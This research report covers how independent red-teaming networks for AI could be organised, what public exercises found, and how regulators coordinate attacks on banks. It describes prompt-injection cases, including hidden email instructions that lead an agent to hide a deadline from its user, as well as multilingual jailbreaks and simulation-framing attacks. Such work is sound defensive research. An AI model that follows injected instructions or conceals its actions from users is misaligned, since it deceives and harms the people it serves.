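# Networks of independent red teamers for AI systems: coordination, professional standards and the role of government

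## What is a network of independent red teamers?

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its flaws. With an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a video generator, red teamers try to make it produce things its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for growing a pathogen or a nude picture of a real person. An independent red teamer is a person or organisation that does this without working for the developer or belonging to it. A network of independent red teamers is a group of such people and organisations that a coordinating body can call on repeatedly under common terms. The coordinating body sets the network's priorities, assigns its tests and receives its findings. It may be the developer itself, a university or a government institute.

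The term "red team" is military in origin. Microsoft dates it to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists borrowed it a few decades ago for people who attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before a real intruder does. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, at first with cybersecurity experts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders to attack its most advanced models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to its own white paper, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). A 2023 US executive order, quoted in the same paper, described red teaming as an organised search for an AI system's weak points, often carried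 out in a controlled setting and together with the developer.

The term "red teaming" became looser as it moved from computer security to AI. A red team in computer security usually tries to get into a particular target, but it is much less clear what counts as "breaking" a chatbot. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing. Participants acknowledged that no best practices for red teaming existed. Most of them thought that it had to involve adversarial methods, though some people in the field dispute even that.

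### Red teaming and its neighbours

The testing of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in 2024 that can hold a spoken conversation, helps distinguish red teaming from other ways of checking an AI system. According to OpenAI's report to the OECD, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 external red teamers had access to successive versions of the model for several months before the launch. Together they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. The testing revealed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, which OpenAI had not intended and which fraudsters could exploit.

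Benchmark testing would probably have missed the problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and somebody has to suspect a failure before they can write a task that measures it. Ahmad and colleagues argue roughly the same point, that human testers are most useful when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. Once the red teamers had found the voice problem, OpenAI could build an automated check that detects departures from the model's preset voices. Red teaming often finds the failures that benchmarks are later written to measure.

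An audit checks a developer's actions against a standard that someone else wrote. An auditor of GPT-4o might ask whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised, and whether anyone with the power to delay the launch heard about the voices. The auditor could answer both questions from records and interviews, without interacting with the model.

A bug bounty offers money for finding a specified kind of flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is typical in form, though it admitted only approved applicants. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get one model, in one product, to answer five biology safety questions without triggering moderation. Bounties can reach many people. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 security researchers in one year across its whole range of products, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking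 sums with expanded bug bounty program*. But a sponsor usually has to say in advance what it will pay for. If OpenAI had offered a prize for making GPT-4o impersonate a celebrity, a tester who heard it impersonate the tester instead might not have been paid.

In practice, people and companies, including OpenAI, blur these distinctions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming, which it describes as stress-testing safeguards, from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try a model on their own scenarios and judge its capabilities. A year earlier, the company's white paper had counted that kind of work as red teaming, including scientists' assessment of how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Readers who see a claim that a developer has "red-teamed" a model should therefore ask what the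 testers were trying to do.

### What "independent" can mean

Not being employed by the developer is the easiest form of independence to check. Ahmad and colleagues sort red teams into internal and external on roughly this basis, as does the definition at the start of this section. Some cases are hard to classify this way, such as the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Employment status also leaves out much of what people mean when they call a tester independent.

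Red teamers from outside a company may still be paid by it. OpenAI pays its external red teamers for their time and offers payment to all the outside organisations that assess its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result of an assessment. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. Testers can also have other stakes. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to an unreleased model may give a red teamer an advantage over rivals in research or business.

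Independence also depends on who chooses the method. In OpenAI's campaigns, the company's staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test. The company also chooses which version of the model the testers see and writes their instructions, though it sometimes leaves these open-ended, and outside experts can add topics once they start. By contrast, the independent laboratories that OpenAI commissions evaluate a model by their own methods. The choice of version matters as much as the instructions, because testers who see only the finished product, with its filters switched on, will have trouble finding out what the underlying model could do.

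Freedom to publish is perhaps the most telling of these, because without it outsiders cannot check the others. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before they publish. They also treat as confidential the outputs of unreleased models and anything the assessor made by using those models. Under terms like these, a tester who heard GPT-4o copy her voice before the launch could not have told the public without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI itself chose to disclose the problem in the model's "system card", a published document on its safety testing.

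### What a standing network adds

CSET describes a single round of red teaming as a snapshot. It can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and its findings start to go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model or its safeguards, so the testing has to be repeated. A developer or government that recruits from scratch each time has to find, vet and contract the right people, often in the few weeks before a launch. A network does most of this work once. When a new speech model needs testing, for example, the coordinating body already knows which members speak Tamil and which understand voice fraud.

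Common terms also make findings easier to compare. Ahmad and colleagues describe what OpenAI asks its red teamers to record: the prompt and the response, the type of problem, a rating of the risk and some account of how the tester arrived at the rating. If every member writes up findings this way, a coordinating body can compare the work of two testers, or of the same tester on two models. If the reports came in different formats, it would first have to work out whether they described the same flaw.

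A network can also carry knowledge from one test to the next. A tester who caught GPT-4o copying voices will know to check for it in the next speech model, and can tell colleagues to do the same. Confidentiality hinders this sharing by limiting what members can tell one another.

A standing group is also more likely than a fresh one to repeat the same tricks, because its members stay the same. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this. When it set up its network, it said it would choose members to suit each project and "emphasize new perspectives" in later rounds.

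### Two networks that developers run

OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network to applicants in 2023. It wanted a pool of experts to draw on throughout a product's life, rather than "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments". The call listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and steganography (the hiding of messages) to child safety and law. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field and could have no conflicts of interest. OpenAI also looked for commitment to AI safety, fluency in more than one language, and people from varied countries and under-represented groups. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI.

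Members of OpenAI's network might contribute as few as five to ten hours a year, and not everyone would work on every model. OpenAI paid members for their work on projects and promised them chances to discuss methods and findings with one another between projects. The work fell under non-disclosure agreements, and some of it could stay confidential indefinitely, though members kept the right to publish their own research. Five hours a year is too little time to get to know a model well, so the design is much better suited to consulting a specialist in Swahili or tax law for an afternoon than to searching a system thoroughly.

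Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though OpenAI said it might reopen them. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still described the network as "extensive", without giving the number of members. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published that September, testers from the network tried to make the company's video generator produce sexual, extremist and violent material, among other things, and to get past its safeguards on young users and on the likenesses of real people. OpenAI says it adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds as a result. This appears to be the last public mention of the network by name. OpenAI's long account of its external testing two months later refers only to "structured red teaming efforts". The company may have folded the network into something else or stopped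 using the name.

Microsoft's network is newer and looser. The company announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft argues that the worst failures of modern AI systems are often found only by people with deep expertise in a subject, a language or a region, and that no company's own team can cover them all. It has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a group of specialists who will take part directly in its red teaming.

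Only the group of specialists is a network in the sense used here. Microsoft did not say in its announcement how it will choose them, what it will pay them or what they may publish. The university money is a gift without conditions. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's laboratory, and NYU (2026) reported the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 recipients received that much, the total was $450,000, a little over 2% of what Microsoft paid bug hunters in a year.

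The recipients of these gifts have great freedom to choose their methods, since Microsoft says it does not want to steer their research towards its products. This also means that none of them has to test anything for Microsoft. University researchers can also have past ties to the company. Tseng came to Washington in spring 2026 from a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. That is not evidence of bias, but a check on current employment alone would miss the connection.

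In both cases the developer picks the members and decides when to call on them. A Swiss pilot was instead coordinated by the university ETH and the Swiss foreign ministry. By mid-January 2024 twelve organisations had committed to it, including Microsoft, the AI developers Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and companies that mostly use AI, such as Roche and Zurich Insurance. The plan was for companies and public research institutions to work together openly to disclose and reduce the most urgent problems. Whether such testing is independent depends on whose model is being tested, since Cohere's engineers would be outsiders when testing an Aleph Alpha model but not when testing their own.

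### Early advice to the British government

On 12 September 2023, RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held an online workshop to inform UK government thinking before that November's AI Safety Summit. Academics, charities, companies, lawyers and officials discussed whether red teaming could identify risks from foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion, so it reports informed opinion rather than experimental results.

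The participants' first complaint was that people used the term loosely. They wanted a shared vocabulary and shared norms about whom to involve, how to run a test and how to pass on the results. CSET's workshop found much the same gap fifteen months later, so the advice evidently had little effect.

They thought red teaming was useful for medium-term risks and for assessing risks that people already know about, but weak on unknown and chronic risks. OpenAI's experience seems to conflict with the point about unknown risks. Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of novel risks first among the purposes of external red teaming, and the GPT-4o voices are one of their examples. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as unknown. A listener can notice within one conversation that a model is copying the user's voice. The point about chronic risks looks stronger. If a year of daily conversation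 with GPT-4o left some users lonelier, no red teamer would find that out in an afternoon.

The workshop also warned against centring a legal mandate on red teaming or any other single method. Participants thought that if governments imposed a requirement on developers, it should be for a whole risk management framework in which red teaming is one tool. If a law required only red teaming, a developer could comply by running a weak test and then treat the matter as settled. This concern is a weak argument against a public network, which could supply one part of a larger framework.

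Two government institutes are natural candidates to coordinate such a network, though their budgets and powers are politically disputed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to OpenAI, AISI and its American counterpart had evaluated the capabilities of the company's o1-preview and o1 models by February 2025. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. In July 2025 it began looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI gave CAISSI's specialists early access so that they could learn how the system fitted together, and they later attacked the released version.

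## What have outside red teamers found, and how far can the results be trusted?

Outside red teamers have found flaws in almost every AI system they have tested in public exercises. It is much harder to tell from their results how often a system fails or whether one system is safer than another.

The first big public red-teaming event took place in 2023 at DEF CON, an American hacker convention. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The results are now out of date because developers have long since replaced the models. But Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that published the findings, later ran four exercises with government bodies, and these exercises are the main precedents for a public network.

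### Four exercises with governments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department, opened its pilot to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled. In September and October 2024, participants tried online to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a television guide reveal spoilers. NIST used these tasks as stand-ins for other risks, with spoilers, for example, representing private or dangerous information that a model should withhold. Kennedy and colleagues mention three language models as targets, while Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, count seven applications from five organisations, perhaps because several applications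 ran on the same model.

Annotators then judged whether the applications had broken their rules. After NIST (2025) calibrated these judgements, 49 out of 267 were violations, or about 18%. This is not the red teamers' success rate, because the 508 conversations that the annotators worked from also include ones with ordinary users and ones that followed a script, and because NIST counted it as a violation when an application withheld harmless information. The judgements were also difficult to make, and before calibration the annotators could not tell whether there was a violation in 111 of the 741 cases where they reached the question.

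The red teamers did not always produce the worst scores. NIST rated applications out of 10, with higher scores for more risk. One meal planner scored 3.39 with the red teamers and 6.30 with eight scripted requests about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs. The score partly reflects how useful the answers were, so an application could do badly by being unhelpful. NIST included ordinary users because it wanted to know what people come across when they use a system, which a determined attacker's success does not show. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

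Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to a second exercise, held in person in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Synthesia, whose video generator was one of the targets, says the government partner was NIST, though Kennedy and colleagues do not name it. The other targets were Meta's language model Llama, the modelling platform Anote and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED. For example, they could use Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati to get Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups. They also assessed NIST's list of generative AI risks and reportedly found some categories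 too vague to use.

NIST never released the full report, so outsiders cannot check the 139 findings or see how many came from each system. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. The case shows that having a government as coordinator does not guarantee publication.

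Synthesia did publish its own share of the results. Its head of security, Martin Tschammer, writes that testers made over 40 attempts to create avatars, and that the company blocked every one that used a person's likeness without consent. Of more than 75 attempts to make videos that broke its content rules, one succeeded, producing a video with confusing claims about sunlight and cancer. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if 40 avatar attempts had all lacked consent, blocking all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, assuming the attempts were independent.

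In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries to test four language models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports more than 1,000 successful prompts from this stage, in English and regional languages. An online round in December brought total participation to over 350, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The University of Tokyo (2024) lists six participants from Japan, who belonged to universities, a national research institute, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association.

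Someone who has never lived in Indonesia would struggle to recognise an Indonesian stereotype or write a prompt that brings it out, so this design can find problems that an English-language test would miss. The results, published in February 2025, included offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, according to a Straits Times article carried by Magzter. The 1,000 prompts do not show which country the models treat worst, because the number from each country also depends on how many testers it sent and how hard they tried.

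In 2026 Singapore ran the exercise again, this time with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries trying to make AI applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's Darshini Ramiah warns that safeguards that look robust in English can fail when users switch language or script, or use regional slang. The Llama findings from CAMLIS are consistent with her warning. Because the two rounds tested different things, comparing them cannot show whether models have become less biased since 2024.

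The US defence department's pilot was the most specialised of the four. More than 200 people took part, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. In its announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the department counted over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". Lisbeth Perez opened her report in the trade outlet MeriTalk by calling them more than 800 vulnerabilities.

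The missing word "potential" matters because a finding could be a dangerous dose or a clumsy sentence, and 40 clinicians could have run into the same problem. The announcement does not name the models or give the number of attempts, so the 800 findings could have come from 1,000 conversations or from 50,000. The total would not help a military hospital choose which of the three models to buy. The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, which may be of more lasting use.

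### The 13-model competition

All four exercises tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now mostly useful as lessons in how to design such exercises. A competition in late 2025 supplied many of the figures they lacked. Gray Swan, a company that runs online red-teaming contests, invited the public to attack 13 leading models. AISI and several developers sponsored the contest, and CAISSI, then called CAISI, helped analyse the data.

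The targets were agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor. Participants attacked them by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads while working for a user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions hidden in a marketing email lead the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

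*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that worked through text-based tools, such as shopping or home automation software (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%).

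The models' general ability explained little of the difference in how often attacks on them succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help people choose a model for an agent.

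The 0.5% success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can easily try again, because only one attempt has to work. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When the researchers reran attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so someone who already has a working attack has a much better chance than 1 in 200.

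The total of 8,648 successes is even less informative than the rates. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so twice as many attempts might have produced about 17,000 without any model being worse. The successes also don't represent 8,648 different flaws, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates and counted an attack with one word changed as new. They found one family of 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

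A single participant wrote all 63. Without that person, several models would have looked safer. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Volunteers are also not a representative sample of attackers. The researchers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to bring about, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the average includes many hopeless attempts by beginners, and a prize pool of $40,000 for 464 people is a weak incentive compared with what a criminal might steal.

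The ranking of the models deserves more trust than the rates, because the website hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of attackers. The ranking still calls for caution, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did well, helped write the paper, and nobody from Google did. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so customers who use other settings may see a different order.

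The researchers tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model also worked on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Red teamers who can practise only on weak models will therefore learn little about the strongest ones, so a network has good reason to negotiate access to the strongest models.

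The same experiment shows how quickly results become outdated. The researchers tried their collection of 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap exists because the collection includes attacks chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, a buyer relying on the contest's figure for Gemini would probably have had outdated information within months.

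Gray Swan now repeats the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the developer Reflection, lists several rounds in 2026, the latest in August. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, that tests agents set up as they are in commercial products. The bounty should show more about real products than simulated scenarios can.

It is risky to judge whether agents have improved by comparing success rates from different contests. In an AISI challenge on the same platform in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. That rate, 3.4%, is almost the same as in the later contest, but the models and tasks were different. The earlier tasks included producing malicious code and misinformation, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The later contest also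 made attackers hide what they had done.

### Is it "security theater"?

Security theater makes people feel safer without making them safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that red teaming comes close to this when companies and officials offer it as the answer to every risk. They do not object to red teaming itself, and they accept that companies may use it well in private.

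Of six early exercises examined, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON in 2023, only three had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Crowds with little time tended to return to behaviour that was easy to elicit, so the harder areas may have gone untested. Organisers had no common standard for what to report.

Their remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, which threat they have in mind and what counts as success. Afterwards they should say who will fix the flaws and how anyone will know the fix worked. The exercises above vary widely in how well they do this. The 13-model competition defined its targets, harms and tests of success, and its organisers published the number of attempts as well as the successes. CAMLIS had defined risk categories, but NIST did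 not release the report, and the defence department published little more than a total.

Synthesia's article shows how a company can use such gaps. In the headline, Synthesia says its systems "withstand" a rigorous NIST test. A company with a worse result would have had little reason to write about it, and without NIST's report nobody can compare their results.

A clear scope and good reporting do not fully answer the charge, because a well-documented exercise can still test the wrong thing. NIST's pilot is open to this objection. Developers presumably work much harder to stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen than to stop it from revealing the ending of a television series, so success with spoilers may reveal little about dangerous requests. To help with a different weakness, CSET suggests that testers also attack a version of the model without its safeguards, which would show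 how much the safeguards contribute.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that organisers invite the public in only after the system exists. A participant can report that a medical chatbot gives bad advice but has no say in whether the hospital should have one. Singh and colleagues still value the events as public education, but they want red teamers to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model's answers.

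The charge is much stronger against the claim that a model is safe because people have red-teamed it than against red teaming itself. If a tester asking in Gujarati can get Llama to help them join a terrorist group, the flaw is real whatever the organisers' motives.

### People and automated attackers

AI systems are better than people at the repetitive parts of red teaming. Dziemian and colleagues needed about 39,000 runs to test how well attacks carried over between models, far too many to do by hand. Language models also sorted the contest's attacks by strategy. An odd answer often has to be reproduced many times before it becomes a convincing finding. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a contest whose organisers added a top tier that required entrants to collect hundreds of samples to show that a flaw was statistically significant. A program can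 collect those samples overnight and repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

Automated attackers can also search for new attacks. Some change a prompt step by step and keep the changes that work better. Others, such as Gray Swan's Shade, are language models trained to attack. These programs are useful against defences that look strong only because they were tested against a fixed list of old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attacks that adapted to their target easily got past defences with a reported failure rate of zero.

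It is difficult to say whether people or programs are better attackers overall, because fair comparisons are rare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports both automated attacks and a human contest with ten models and five defences. A human attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's original task, a condition the automated attacks did not have to meet. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, although brevity does not make an attack more likely to work. A lower success rate for the human competitors would therefore not prove that people are worse attackers.

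The main weakness of automated red teaming, as of benchmarks, is that somebody has to define success in advance, so a program could easily have missed GPT-4o's copied voices. Feffer and colleagues found a similar limit when language models attack other language models. The classifiers used to judge whether a reply is offensive are trained on existing datasets, which contain only certain kinds of offence.

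Testing in several languages makes this worse. A program can translate an attack into Telugu in a second, but someone still has to judge the answer. Human adjudicators at the DEF CON contest also had trouble grading Japanese and Korean samples, so the organisers accepted only English. Singapore avoided the problem by recruiting people who knew the languages and the places.

Developers are using automation alongside human testers. Reflection's report on Beam, for example, covers both Shade and the human contest. In the military medical pilot, a program could have checked every new version of the models for each of the 800 findings, but it would probably have taken a clinician to notice that an otherwise accurate summary left out the patient's penicillin allergy.

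## How can a public body coordinate the work?

Most public red-teaming exercises end after a few days or weeks, so a public body that wants a network must be able to call participants back. It can keep a standing roster of outside testers and hire them by contract, run a hub that borrows experts from several government agencies, hold open competitions with public judges, or share the work with institutes in other countries. The table compares these four options. The starting times are rough estimates.

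| | Who chooses the targets | Who pays | Time to start a test | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing roster | The coordinating body | The coordinating body | Days or weeks, after months of setting up | Risks that nobody on the roster understands |
| Government hub | The chair and the member agencies | Each agency, for its own staff | Days or weeks, if the experts are free | Public scrutiny, and harms outside the agencies' fields |
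| Open competition | The organiser and sponsors | Sponsors, often including developers | One to three months | Dangerous or secret material |
| Cooperation between institutes | The institutes, by agreement | Each institute, for its own staff | Months for a first joint test | Urgent tests, and information that one country will not share |

### Rosters, hubs, competitions and foreign partners

A standing roster is the simplest form of network. The coordinating body and its testers first agree on fees, confidentiality, liability and rules of engagement (the written limits of a test). The body can then send a short work order for each job. OpenAI's network worked roughly like this, but some of its members gave only five to ten hours a year. A public body would need to buy much more of each tester's time. It would also need to make sure good testers are free when a developer gives two weeks' notice,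 for example by guaranteeing them 20 paid days a year.

The main example of a hub is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They work together on test methods, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in fields such as nuclear, biological and computer security.

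A hub gives the chair access to people it could not easily hire. A weapons chemist at a national laboratory, for example, may know classified details that a private red teamer has no right to see. But borrowed experts still have another employer, which can limit their time for red teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, describes how one member, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), planned to rely on its existing vulnerability management staff for much of its contribution. These staff also test the systems of other federal agencies and outside organisations, and they would probably have little time to test a new chatbot in the week of a serious cyberattack.

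Secrecy is another drawback. NIST's page on the taskforce lists its members and aims but no completed tests, so readers cannot tell from it how much testing the agencies have done together.

Competitions reach far more people. In spring 2025, AISI and Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge in which participants attacked AI agents without knowing which company had made them. According to Gray Swan (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported the challenge, and the prize pool grew to $170,000. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, so the prizes cost about nine cents per attempt. That excludes the much larger cost of building the platform and running the models.

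The US institute joined as a co-judge, which Gray Swan announced on 2 April, four days before submissions closed. Judging let a second government take part without having to build a platform or recruit anyone. Judges from public bodies are also useful when developers help to fund a contest against their own models, because those developers have an interest in what counts as a success.

Developers can fund red-teaming contests without government help. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A public body therefore contributes little by adding prize money. It can do more by judging contests, or by paying for ones on risks that no sponsor wants to advertise.

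Contests that anyone can enter are unsuitable for dangerous material. Gray Swan's public platform offers only models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with the safeguards off, which admit only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. People who do well on the public platform may be invited to join its paid or private testing work. A public body could copy this arrangement and use competitions to find members for its roster.

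But a public body should not count on the same people taking part every time. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people still belong to the company's online community, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested.

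Countries cooperate formally through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The clearest examples of shared red-teaming work are narrower projects. The British and American institutes both evaluated OpenAI's o1 models, and the American institute helped judge the spring 2025 challenge and analyse the 13-model competition later that year. Governments can agree on a single task more easily than on a common programme, because they do not have to agree on which risks matter most. Their priorities can also change suddenly, as when the US Commerce Secretary re-established the American institute under a new name in 2025.

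A public body would probably do best to start with a roster of red teamers. It could then choose its own targets and pay the same people for weeks of work, which it cannot do with a competition. It would need a hub for questions that involve classified knowledge, and foreign partners mainly for languages and for sharing results.

### How regulators coordinate attacks on banks

Financial regulators already do something similar. In CBEST, which British regulators have used since 2014, an outside company attacks a bank's live computer systems under the regulator's supervision. Authorities in the European Union use a closely related framework called TIBER-EU. The main accounts of the two processes are the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024 edition) and the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

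A test usually begins with a letter from the regulator. British regulators choose banks as part of their normal supervision or after an incident, and a bank can also ask for a test. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to undergo a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (*ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025).

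The bank then forms a control group of a few senior employees. They are the only staff who know about the test, because it also checks whether the bank's defenders notice the attack. The control group manages the project, hires the outside companies and can stop the test if it threatens a live system. The regulator has to approve any change to the group's membership.

The next step is scoping. In Britain, the regulator proposes which of the bank's services to test, such as payments, and the bank identifies the computer systems behind them. They agree on what the attackers should try to do. Under TIBER-EU, the control group sets at least one "flag" for each system, a concrete goal such as reading a protected database. The authority's test manager checks these choices.

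An outside company spends about ten weeks gathering threat intelligence. It studies which criminals or hostile states might attack this bank, how they usually work and what they could learn about it from public sources. It uses these findings to write attack scenarios, which the regulator reviews with the bank and the testers at a three-hour workshop.

The attack takes about 14 weeks in Britain and at least 12 under TIBER-EU, with progress meetings usually every week. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, if the authority agrees. A real criminal might spend months breaking in. A leg-up leaves the testers time to find out what an intruder could do once inside.

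After the attack, the attackers and defenders review it together. Under TIBER-EU, the attackers have four weeks to report. The defenders then write their own account, and within ten weeks of the end of the attack the two teams replay it step by step. They also hold a joint exercise to discuss what else the attackers could have tried, which the 2025 update made compulsory, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. In Britain, the regulator arranges a review workshop where the testers explain how far they got and what they could have done with more time.

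Finally, the bank writes a remediation plan. The ECB requires it to cover the causes of each weakness, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. British regulators comment on the draft and then check the bank's progress for six to 12 months or longer. EU authorities sign an attestation that the bank followed the rules, so that authorities in other countries can accept the test instead of ordering their own. A bank cannot pass or fail the test, but a test manager can refuse the attestation if, for example, someone tipped off the defenders.

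A British test takes nine to 12 months on average. The indicative times for each phase in the Bank of England's guide add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months. Hiring the outside companies, which the guide describes as a common source of variation, may explain part of the difference.

### What carries over to AI

In banking, the regulator orders the test, influences its scope and follows up the results, but does not carry out the attack, so a small public team can oversee many tests. This division of labour suits AI red teaming too. However, the tested company chooses and pays the testers in banking, and an AI coordinating body might want to hire them itself.

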